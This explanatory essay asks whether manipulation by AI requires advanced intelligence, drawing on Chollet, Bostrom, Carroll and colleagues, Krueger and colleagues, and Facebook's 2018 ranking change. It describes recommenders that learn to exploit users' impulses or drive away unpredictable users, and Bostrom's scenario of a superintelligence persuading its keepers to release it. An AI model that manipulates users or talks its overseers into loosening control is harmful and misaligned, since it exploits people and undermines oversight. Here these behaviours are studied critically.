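# Does AI manipulation need advanced intelligence, or can ordinary engagement-optimising systems do it?

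## What counts as manipulation, and what the disagreement is about

An AI system manipulates a person when it influences them by exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. Persuasion is a wider category that covers any message that changes someone's mind or behaviour, including honest argument. Some researchers write about the software that decides which posts and videos people see on social media, much of it technically simple. Others write about chatbots, or about hypothetical AI systems far more capable than any person. They disagree on whether the simple software can manipulate anybody, or whether manipulation worth worrying about requires high intelligence.

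To tell whether a particular system manipulates people without advanced intelligence, we need to know what it optimises, how capable it is, how its users change, and whether that change amounts to manipulation. The last of these is hard to judge because philosophers and computer scientists have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and the answer depends partly on which definition is used.

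### Chollet, The Verge and Bostrom

François Chollet, then a deep learning researcher at Google, argued in March 2018 that simple systems can manipulate people. That month, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that had assisted Donald Trump's election campaign, had improperly acquired information on 50 million Facebook users. Chollet thought the loss of privacy was the lesser problem. "Facebook is, in effect, in control of your political beliefs and your worldview," he wrote in a Twitter thread that went viral, according to Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018). About a week later he published an essay, *What Worries Me About AI*, which is dated 28 March on his website.

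In passages that appear in Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You* (2018), the essay describes some of the ways a social network could manipulate its users. The network records what users see and how their views change afterwards. Its algorithm may find that certain content shifted people with a similar psychological profile in the wanted direction, and it can then show that content to the next person who fits. The network can also surround approved opinions with likes and unapproved ones with hostile replies, some of them from bots. These methods need records of past reactions and a way to match similar users, but no understanding of people, so Chollet could write that mass manipulation "does not necessarily require very advanced AI". He wasn't assuming dramatic progress either, and four months earlier he had published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion,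 in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

In Chollet's scenario, someone at a company or in a government chooses the views that users are to end up with. Later writers mostly discuss manipulation that nobody intends. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether a system that optimises only for clicks or viewing time could come to manipulate people without anyone meaning it to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that such systems change what users want to make them easier to predict. The claim that manipulation can be unintended is the more surprising one, and Chollet's essay supports it less than its readers sometimes suppose.

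The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind, so do a lot of other tech companies* (2018) replied to the Twitter thread before the essay came out. It relied largely on Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, who cited an estimate that one additional advertisement shifts the partisan vote of about two people in 10,000. He added that online "echo chambers" are less common than people think, and that economists had found that polarisation in the United States grew fastest among the elderly, who use the internet least. The article says that people fall for bad information all the time, but that their political convictions rest on emotion and identity, and neither facts nor lies change them easily.

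The evidence is good, but all of it concerns votes and political identity, which are among the hardest things to change in a person. The estimated effect of one extra advertisement is also a poor guide to the effect of a feed that someone reads every day for years. The Verge concedes that YouTube's recommendation algorithm routinely pointed to extremist content with no malicious intent behind it, which is close to what believers in accidental manipulation claim. On the other side, Chollet's claim that social networks have had "significant results" in manipulating people is an assertion rather than a measurement.

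In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" that a superintelligent AI might have, along with others such as hacking and strategic planning. Social manipulation could let such an AI recruit human supporters, persuade its keepers to release it, or win a government's support for some course of action. Bostrom does not say that weaker systems cannot manipulate anyone. These feats probably take a detailed model of a particular person and a plan that runs over many exchanges, but getting someone to watch one more video takes neither. Some of the dispute comes from using the word "manipulation" for outcomes of such different size.

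### How an engagement-optimising system works

Engagement is user activity that a company can measure, such as clicks, comments, minutes watched, messages sent and return visits. An engagement-optimising system selects outputs by how much engagement they produce, or is scored on that engagement during training. Recommender systems, which select and order items that people have made, are a familiar example.

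When a user opens the app, the system gathers a pool of candidate posts or videos. For each candidate a statistical model, fitted to records of what users did in the past, predicts what this user will do with it. The system then combines the predictions into one number, for instance

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × expected minutes watched

where P stands for a probability and engineers set the weights w. The highest-scoring items appear first. What the user does next goes into the records, and the next version of the model learns from it.

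The company would presumably like to know whether an item is worth the user's while. It cannot observe that, so it uses a proxy metric, something measurable that stands in for it. Clicks and minutes spent often go together with value to the user, but a misleading headline can get clicks without being worth reading. A system that searches hard for high scores will find such cases along with the honest ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Carroll and colleagues note that recommender companies have had to add explicit rules to push angry content and clickbait down the rankings. They take this as some evidence that real systems had learned to promote such material, though they allow that its supply and its spread through networks probably explain part of the pattern.

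The system's optimisation horizon, or how far ahead it optimises, also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a video site has to choose between a stand-alone 12-minute film and the first 10-minute episode of a very long series. A system that maximises minutes on the next video alone picks the film. But suppose viewers go on to another episode with probability 0.8, and from one stand-alone film to another with probability 0.5. Expected total viewing is then 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 minutes for the series and 12 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 24 minutes for films, so a system that maximises total viewing picks the series.

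Viewers may keep watching because they enjoy the series, or because of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because one has already spent time on it. The arithmetic is the same either way, since the system needs only the number 0.8, which can be calculated from the records without any information about why people stay.

### The video series under four tests

The series comes from Carroll and colleagues, who offer it as a case where manipulation could be advantageous. They also propose incentive, intent, covertness and harm as four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ. Applying each axis to the example gives a different sort of answer.

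A system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues identify such incentives with a causal influence diagram, a chart of which quantities affect which. A video site's choice of what to show affects the viewer's state, meaning their mood, their habits and how much of a series they have already watched. That state affects what they watch later, and later viewing adds to the reward. The system has an incentive to influence the viewer's state if a path in the diagram runs from its choice, through that state, to its reward. Such a path exists if the site rewards the system for total viewing. If the site counts only the next video, the system has no incentive to start someone on a series for the sake of later viewing. It can still gain reward from a viewer who has already watched five episodes by offering the sixth, because past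 viewers at that point tended to click.

Intent is harder to define. Carroll and colleagues use the word without any claim about minds. They say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, but they admit that nobody has settled how to measure this. They also report a definition by their co-author Henry Ashton, which borrows from criminal law. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result when it occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The video site could have shown something else, it logs viewing time, and viewing time is its reward. If it foresees anything, it foresees more viewing time, but not that a viewer will feel trapped, because none of its variables represents that feeling. On this definition, the site may intend the extra viewing but not the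 entrapment, so whether it manipulates viewers depends largely on which of the two one thinks manipulation consists in.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. A viewer who sees the next episode in the queue knows that the site is designed to keep them watching, but probably does not know that it suggested this series because people who start it have trouble stopping. Carroll and colleagues find no answer that holds in every context to which kind of ignorance counts, but they think some covertness is likely a prerequisite for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and assents, and coercion if the person knows about it and does not assent.

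The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He describes a woman who works in online marketing and knows how behavioural targeting works. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She recognises the targeting and tries to ignore it, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk thinks she has been manipulated even though she could see it happening. His deeper objection is that if manipulation has to be hidden, whether it happened depends on how alert the victim was, when it should depend on what the manipulator did. A viewer who knows better but still clicks on the next episode at two in the morning is a case of the same type, and it would be odd to clear the site because its users are well informed.

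Carroll and colleagues report a definition on which an action harms a person if they would have been better off on balance without it. Even if a viewer's full diary showed that they had lost a month of sleep or found a favourite show, judging harm would still require a comparison. That could be with a random recommendation, a list in date order, a competitor's system or no platform at all. One suggestion is to ask users beforehand how much time they would want to spend on the site next month, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This lets users set the standard, but platforms have an obvious conflict of interest when users want to spend little time on the site or disapprove of the change.

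### Whether manipulation needs an intention

On one view, recommender systems cannot manipulate anyone, whatever damage their output does. The argument is that manipulating someone means influencing them on purpose, and a recommender system has no purposes; it multiplies numbers and sorts a list.

The premise about purpose has support in the literature. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence another person's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Under this definition, the technology is a tool that someone uses. An example in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) also shows why a definition might require intent. Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger at dinner who looks like the former partner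 he used to drink with, and he suddenly has a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires in a way that bypassed his reason, but nobody would say that the stranger manipulated him. Without a condition about intent, or something to replace it, accidents like this would count as manipulation.

One reply accepts the argument but attributes the intent to the company behind the software, so that the company is manipulating people and the software is not. This fits Chollet's scenario, where an owner has chosen the views to promote. It fits less well when the result surprises the company. The Cardiff post describes a hypothetical engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements of interest, measured by time watched and clicks. After some training, it shows all kinds of American users extremist videos urging insurrection, paired with gun advertisements,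 because both sympathisers and horrified onlookers keep watching. It is hard to say that the engineer intended to manipulate anyone, since they only wanted to match people with things they already liked and had no idea this would happen.

The philosopher Marcia Baron sets a weaker requirement. As Carroll and colleagues summarise her account, manipulators need not be aware of any intent to manipulate. It is enough that they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how. A company that wants viewing time and never checks how its system gets it seems to qualify. A company that has seen the insurrection videos and left the system running qualifies more clearly. The engineer on the first day probably does not. This view is attractive because it still treats people as the manipulators, without requiring that any of them thought about sunk costs.

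Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence and gives two conditions. The manipulator aims to use some method to get a person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for it. A recommender that scores items on minutes watched easily meets the second condition, since its score contains no term for reasons. Whether it meets the first is less clear, because it would need to have an aim. Klenk says that recommender systems may be agents "in a relevant sense", but he does not show that they are, so his account weakens the requirement of intention without removing it. The account also covers parents who steer small children and governments that set helpful defaults. Klenk accepts this because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, so a critic who applies his definition to a video site has to argue separately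 that the site did wrong. He later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the earlier term suggested lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care.

*Manipulative Machines*, a paper by Jessica Pepp and her co-authors that the Cardiff University post summarises, goes furthest by replacing intention with an explanatory condition. On this account, a feature or behaviour is manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency is part of why the feature is there. Daniel's stranger does not meet this condition, because the effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks the way they do. The Instagram algorithm meets it, since it shows insurrection videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to. The post concludes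 that the algorithm itself is the manipulator and that companies have a duty of precaution before they release it.

This account suits machine learning well, since training keeps whatever scores highly, which is the kind of explanation the definition requires. It also makes it partly a factual question whether recommending the video series is manipulative. The recommendation is manipulative if the series ranks at the top because people who have put in ten hours cannot bring themselves to stop, but not if it ranks there because people love it. The phrase about bypassing rational decision-making remains difficult to apply, because a viewer in the middle of a series seldom knows which of these reasons is keeping them watching.

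These views differ on how much intelligence manipulation requires. If it requires planning the effect on the person, then by definition only fairly capable systems can manipulate. On Pepp and her co-authors' account, a formula with three weights can manipulate, provided that selection for results has shaped it.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation also applies to either objective or effect. A provider therefore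 cannot avoid these bans merely by showing that it did not aim to distort behaviour. However, intent still matters to some extent when a court decides whether a technique is "purposefully manipulative", and it is not obvious how that phrase applies to a tactic that a system learned in training without anyone designing it. The requirement of significant harm probably excludes most cases in which someone spends longer than they intended watching a video series.

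Other bodies of law also differ on whether intent is required. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American law on deceptive trade practices does not require intent, but courts still treat proof of it as key evidence.

### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

When a system would come to behave like this is a separate question from whether the behaviour counts as manipulation. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines three terms for answering it. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the system's performance. It is revealed if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner actually does so.

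Their example is a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by ending up with an audience that is easier to predict, for instance because the less predictable users get annoyed and leave. If some types of user are easier to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive the rest away. That incentive stays hidden from a learner that gets no data on how its recommendations affect who comes back.

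Changing the training procedure can reveal an incentive to shape the audience, even when the scoring stays the same. Population-based training, the method that Krueger and colleagues examine, runs many learners side by side. At intervals it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to every learner's settings. None of the learners plans ahead, but one that happens to make its audience more predictable scores better by the end of the interval, so the procedure copies it and the behaviour spreads.

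Capability matters most at the final step. Krueger and colleagues list reasons why a learner might not pursue an incentive even after training has revealed it. Working out which recommendations drive people away may be too difficult, there may be too little data, or another strategy may raise the score more. The capability required varies enormously with the behaviour. A system needs an estimate of how often people continue in order to exploit the long series, but it needs far more to talk a guarded person out of their savings over three months.

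Carroll and colleagues observe, however, that whether a system has an incentive to change people depends on how much power it has over them. If its outputs hardly affect anyone, it has nothing to gain by trying, but it often does have something to gain if it can influence people easily. A more persuasive system may therefore have incentives that a less persuasive one scored the same way lacks.

The two camps are less opposed than they sound, and both can be right about the same platform. Those who worry about simple systems are mostly pointing at incentives that exist today, while those who say serious manipulation needs capability are mostly talking about whether a system can pursue those incentives. A system's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it has no incentive to behave badly, because a weak learner and a learner with nothing to gain look alike from outside. If weakness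 was the only obstacle, a company that switched to a stronger model and kept the same metric could get behaviour it had never seen before.

### Where the intelligence sits

Asking how intelligent a system must be to manipulate people assumes that we know where to look for the intelligence. The Mind Matters article on Chollet compares social media to a supermarket, with its theatrical lighting, counterclockwise floor plan and confusing layout that keeps shoppers in the store longer. The article's point is that shoppers remain free to go elsewhere. But the comparison also shows that something with no intelligence can influence people, since the people who arranged the shelves did the planning.

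The intelligence behind a recommender system is spread across the running system, the training that produced it, and the people around it. When a user opens the app, the running system may only compute scores and sort. Training may have searched the reactions of millions of people for what holds attention, and it can find a tactic that no engineer thought of. Writers and video makers notice what the ranking rewards and produce more of it, while staff test changes and keep the ones that improve the metrics. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this routine of retraining and tuning may itself act as an outer training loop, pushing a system built for short-term clicks towards whatever long-term strategy most increases the company's profits.

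The claim that a simple algorithm manipulated its users may be true of the algorithm and still leave out most of the cleverness involved, which came from content makers and testers. To show that manipulation needs no intelligence, researchers would have to remove these people and see whether it still happens. They can do this in a simulation but not on a live platform, so they have to consider the role of these people when interpreting evidence from live platforms.

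Whether a system selects messages or composes them also matters. A recommender can only choose from what people have already made, so it cannot show a reader the article that would change their mind if nobody has written it. A language model can write that article for that one reader and answer objections as they come up. Chollet expected this only "in the long run", when an algorithm might generate maximally effective content from scratch. Five years later, Carroll and colleagues could already cite a study in which language models wrote political messages as persuasive as those written by people.

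A generative system has to produce its own content, whereas a recommender selects content that people have made, so the generative system's own capability probably matters more. Tests comparing the persuasiveness of weaker and stronger models bear directly on this. A generative model can also learn to manipulate without any incentive to do so, such as a reward for keeping people's attention. Novels and internet text are full of people manipulating each other, and a model trained to imitate such text can reproduce the behaviour when a prompt calls for it.

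## Facebook's 2018 change to how posts were ranked

In January 2018 Facebook changed the formula it used to choose which posts users saw first. The new version favoured posts likely to draw comments, reshares and emoji reactions, and the company said the change would bring friends and families closer together. By the end of that year staff were warning that articles which drew hostile comments got more clicks, and political parties soon told the company that they had made their own posts more negative to compete. Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed many of the internal documents to American regulators and Congress in 2021, so outsiders know an unusual amount about this system. The system was also simple, so if it manipulated people, manipulation doesn't need advanced intelligence.

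### From a thousand posts to a feed

Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), three Facebook managers, explain the ranking in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* through an invented user called Juan. When Juan opens the app, the system collects everything his friends, groups and pages have posted since his last visit. It adds older posts he hasn't seen, and posts he has seen that his friends have since started discussing. A small, fast model cuts these candidates, usually more than a thousand, to about 500. Larger neural networks then predict how likely Juan is to like each one, comment on it, share it and so on. The system scores and sorts the posts, then spreads out the types of content so that he doesn't get several videos in a row.

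Facebook's engineers published a formula, which Social Media Today reproduces. Like the general formula given earlier, it is a weighted sum of predictions. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pieced together the 2018 version from the company's descriptions and the leaked documents. According to his *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), that version also multiplied the sum by a figure for how close the user was to the poster.

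Engineers set the weights by hand, while machine-learning models predict the probabilities. Nearly all the sophistication is in the models. Narayanan reduces their method to using records of behaviour to find how similar users engaged with similar posts. Social media companies employ hundreds of psychologists, but he says that little human knowledge about what makes a good recommendation goes into the algorithms. The predictions aren't very good for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them. The methods work mainly because they are accurate across large numbers of people.

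The system doesn't model what Juan believes or fears, and it doesn't plan ahead by picking today's post to make him easier to please next month. Some of its predictions do go beyond the next click. Facebook estimated how many people further down a chain of reshares would comment on a post, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, now lists a prediction of whether a user's response to a page will encourage its owner to post more. But each of these predictions is just another term in the sum used to rank posts. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning might find a strategy that runs over many visits, but the reported formula includes no search for one.

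### What Facebook wanted

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, promised more posts that inspire "back-and-forth discussion" between friends, and fewer videos and articles from businesses. He said Facebook would keep demoting engagement bait, or posts that goad people into commenting. Fortune (2018) quoted Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, as telling product teams that their goal was changing from relevant content to "more meaningful social interactions", which staff shortened to MSI. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's wellbeing than talking to each other, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

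Facebook had another reason for the change, which it publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and nobody could work out why. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reports a fear inside the company that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Keeping users engaged and looking after them don't have to conflict. One employee made the business case in a training video: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

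Under the new points system, a like earned 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text earned 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Metz explains in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021) that a comment counted as significant if it had at least about five distinct words. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the people interacting were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

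Staff had little more than a month to choose these weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected how well a response encourages someone to post again. That is a sensible aim if people are posting less, but it doesn't measure whether anyone was glad to have read the post. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the work looked quite limited, since the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

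### Two invented posts

Suppose the system has two posts to rank for one user. Post A is a cousin's holiday photo, and Post B is a political page's attack on a rival party. Both posts and all the probabilities below are invented. The first set of weights is from 2018. The second uses the reaction and reshare weights Facebook had adopted by late 2020. It keeps the comment weight at 30 because, according to Narayanan, that weight stayed high in 2020.

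| Predicted action | Post A | Post B | 2018 weight | Late 2020 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.40 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| "Love" reaction | 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| "Angry" reaction | 0 | 0.12 | 5 | 0 |
| Reshare without text | 0 | 0.06 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Significant comment | 0.02 | 0.03 | 30 | 30 |

With the 2018 weights, post A, the photo, scores 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.40 and post B, the attack, scores 0.06 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.90 = 1.86. The attack ranks first, although the user is more than six times as likely to like the photo. For the same user with the same habits, the later weights put the photo first, because A scores 0.40 + 0.16 + 0.60 = 1.16 and B scores 0.06 + 0 + 0.09 + 0.90 = 1.05.

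A small change in wording can reverse the new order. If the page words its attack so that four readers in a hundred comment instead of three, B's score rises to 1.35 and it overtakes the photo again. Narayanan suspects something like this happened, and that the 2020 fix raised the ranking of posts that provoke comments, though he says nobody can know without more documents.

The closeness multipliers should have protected the cousin's photo. If everyone arguing under the attack is a stranger, its 2018 score falls to 0.3 × 1.86 = 0.56. But when a friend reshares the attack and other friends join the argument, the system discounts its score less. This may be part of why Facebook's data scientists repeatedly focused on reshares when they looked for the cause of the problem.

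### What staff found

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that publishers' most divisive content was going viral. He cited a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A Facebook researcher looked into the complaint that November and found that articles with more negative comments got more clicks, for BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites.

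Political parties told the company much the same. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split between positive and negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but that in the end "you use what works".

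Some of those who blamed the ranking change had a motive to do so. Facebook was a major source of BuzzFeed's readers, and the publisher's overall traffic had just fallen by 13%. Political parties that had turned nasty also had reason to blame someone else. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier under any ranking. Breitbart, a combative right-wing news site, lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, though a ranking that rewarded anger might have been expected to help it. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Still, people with different interests in several countries described the same incentive, and the company's own data on clicks matched their accounts.

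*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), made the "angry" emoji the best-known part of the story. Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, before the MSI change. One employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague answered, "It's possible." In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news.

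Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post had made too much of anger, since Facebook gave the extra weight to all five new emojis. The Post's own figures support this objection. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. At five points each, the "angry" clicks come to about 2 billion points and the "love" clicks to 55 billion. Anger can't have decided the order of most people's feeds, but it could decide how highly Facebook ranked the posts where angry clicks were concentrated, and those posts were disproportionately bad ones.

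### How the weights came down

Facebook lowered the value of every emoji reaction from five likes to four in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020 it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. It also cut the value of a reshare to 1.5 likes and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. In spring 2020, it removed much of the boost that civic and health posts received if they were likely to get comments and shares as they spread through a chain of strangers.

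Staff wanted to extend that last change to everything else. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed this to Zuckerberg and reported that he was open to testing it but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 the company announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

According to Merrill and Oremus, Facebook's data scientists found that after the change to the angry emoji, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the platform stayed the same. Facebook made other adjustments around the same time, so this change may not explain all of the improvement. But if the extra anger of the preceding years had been increasing engagement, activity should have fallen somewhat.

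Other incidents show how crude the ranking system was. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post got a few hundred points, and a handful got as many as a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, but a post with a billion points would still far outrank an average one. Live videos could carry a weight of up to 600, and the company capped it at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. These failures went unnoticed for long periods because the formula was complicated to run and nobody had checked, not because the system hid them, as a very capable one might have.

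### Why more engagement can leave people worse off

Facebook assumed that people would be better off if they interacted more. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled mathematically how that assumption can fail. In their model, what users choose on impulse differs from what they want on reflection. The platform tries to maximise users' wellbeing but sees only their engagement, which mostly reflects their impulses. Users can therefore spend long sessions on the platform and get very little out of them. A company can also make a series of changes that each raise engagement, until users abruptly quit.

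An example with invented numbers shows how. After each post, a user goes on to the next with probability p, so an average session lasts 1 ÷ (1 − p) posts. Her impulses determine p. The value of a post is what she would think it was worth on reflection, minus the value of her time. On the original feed, p is 0.8 and the average post is worth 2, so she reads 5 posts for a total value of 10. The company adds some bait, which raises p to 0.9 but lowers the average value to 0.5, so she reads 10 posts for a total of 5. With more bait, p reaches 0.95 and the average value falls to −0.5, so she reads 20 posts for a total of −10. The company's charts show engagement doubling twice before she deletes the app.

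The company could also have raised p to 0.9 by finding posts that were just as good as before and better suited to her. She would still read 10 posts, but would get 20 from them instead of 5. The records of how long she stayed would be identical in both cases. Kleinberg and his co-authors make the general point that changes to content that raise engagement can leave users either more or less happy, and they work out for which ranges of content more engagement fails to help. Their result doesn't measure how often real platforms raise engagement while making users less happy. Narayanan mentions what looks like one instance from Facebook's own tests, in which sending people more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year.

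The 2018 change does not fit this model well in one respect. The worry about impulse applies most clearly to passive signals, such as how long someone lingers on a video before swiping. Facebook was moving towards signals that take effort, on the theory that effort shows that people care. A five-word comment does take more thought than a tap, but any strong feeling can prompt that effort, and people put it into insults as well as kind words. In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said that their feeds had got worse, while tests that August showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day.

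### The people around the formula

Narayanan calls social media a complex system, one whose behaviour comes from its parts but is hard to predict from any of them. He compares it to road traffic, where adding a road can slow everybody down. Designers, users and the people who make posts keep adjusting to one another, so he thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the algorithm or its users are to blame for a feed full of quarrels. The formula put the BuzzFeed article in front of people who would argue about it, and their arguments raised its score. BuzzFeed saw the numbers and felt pressure to make more articles like it. Narayanan says researchers are still far from being able to trace these loops, partly because platforms give them too little access.

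He also uses a simulated network to show how small changes can misfire. Making users 10% less likely to see a particular post hardly affected how far it spread, but making them 20% less likely to see it cut its audience to about a tenth. He thinks engineers who adjust a few weights have very little control over the results.

This is less persuasive as an excuse than as a point about the size of the effects. At least one employee predicted the general problem with the emoji weights, a memo had described how the incentives affected publishers by November 2018, and the parties complained the following spring. From then on the company knew roughly what its formula was doing, even if it couldn't have forecast the numbers.

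### Whether it was manipulation

Facebook has rejected the word "manipulative". Clegg (2021), then the company's head of global affairs, complained in *You and the Algorithm* that critics treat people as "the playthings of manipulative algorithmic systems", powerless and robbed of free will. After the Wall Street Journal published its articles, Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, denied that the company ignores inconvenient research and said that some proposed fixes do more harm than the problem. He did not discuss the weights. He is right that people on Facebook have free will, but people can be manipulated without losing it. Klenk's marketing expert, for example, sees through the baby advertisements and still starts to doubt herself.

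Some of what happened was certainly covert. In 2017 Facebook told the news site Mashable that it weighted reactions "a little more than likes", when it actually weighted them five times as much. Zuckerberg publicly encouraged a user to press "angry" to signal dislike, although pressing it would bring more posts of the same kind. Anyone who followed that advice was trying to use their judgement, but the system counted their dislike as interest. This error is a poor example of manipulation, though, because Facebook gained little or nothing from it, as the later removal of the weight suggests.

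That removal matters on the account that Pepp and her co-authors give, where a feature is manipulative only if it is there partly because it tends to bypass people's judgement. The angry emoji's weight fails that condition, because Facebook had set it high out of a habit of giving new features high weights to get people to use them. The boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares is a stronger candidate. Staff told Zuckerberg that it spread false and divisive posts, and he was unwilling to remove it if that meant fewer interactions. But on this account, those interactions must also have come from people whose judgement had been bypassed, and no document establishes that. People can write angry comments after careful thought, and some Facebook employees defended anger on these grounds, pointing out that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it.

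Baron's weaker standard requires only that someone pursued an aim recklessly. By that standard, Facebook looks innocent in January 2018 but much less so by April 2020, because people who had read the memos had acted recklessly.

Facebook's ranking formula was a weighted sum with no model of any user. It put provocative posts in front of more people, though nobody had designed it to do that, which supports the concern about simple systems. But people wrote the posts, and professional social media teams worked out what would provoke readers by studying their own results and trying again. If manipulation took place, much of the skill in it was human. The documents don't show how much of the anger came from the formula promoting the worst of what people were already posting, and how much from people posting worse things to get ranked higher. They also contain very little about whether readers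 changed. One employee wrote of watching their own mother become polarised, but one case proves nothing. Experiments that switch ranking on and off are better evidence of whether it changes readers.

### The verdicts of 2026

American juries have since considered whether engagement-driven products harm people, but almost entirely without addressing how posts are ranked. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and running their platforms and had failed to warn users of the dangers. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta bearing 70% of the responsibility. The jurors were not unanimous.

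The judge narrowed the verdict's meaning by telling jurors to disregard the content Kaley saw, because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, her lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, and had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. Meta blamed a turbulent home life for her harm. YouTube said she had averaged one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, so the jury did not rule on them.

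This was a finding about design. A company can be negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care, without manipulating anyone. The punitive damages rested on a finding of "malice, oppression or fraud", which is closer to manipulation, but the jury could have found malice or oppression without finding any deception. An endless feed also takes no intelligence to operate. It would work with posts in random order, though presumably less well.

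A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's child exploitation laws. That verdict has even less to do with how feeds rank posts than the Los Angeles one.

The Los Angeles case is a bellwether, a trial whose outcome helps both sides judge what similar lawsuits are worth. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026), and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

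## Experiments that switched engagement-based feeds on and off

The leaked Facebook documents could not show whether ranking changes readers. To find out, researchers have to give similar groups of people different feeds and compare the groups afterwards. Most experiments compare a feed ranked by predicted engagement with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows and involves no prediction.

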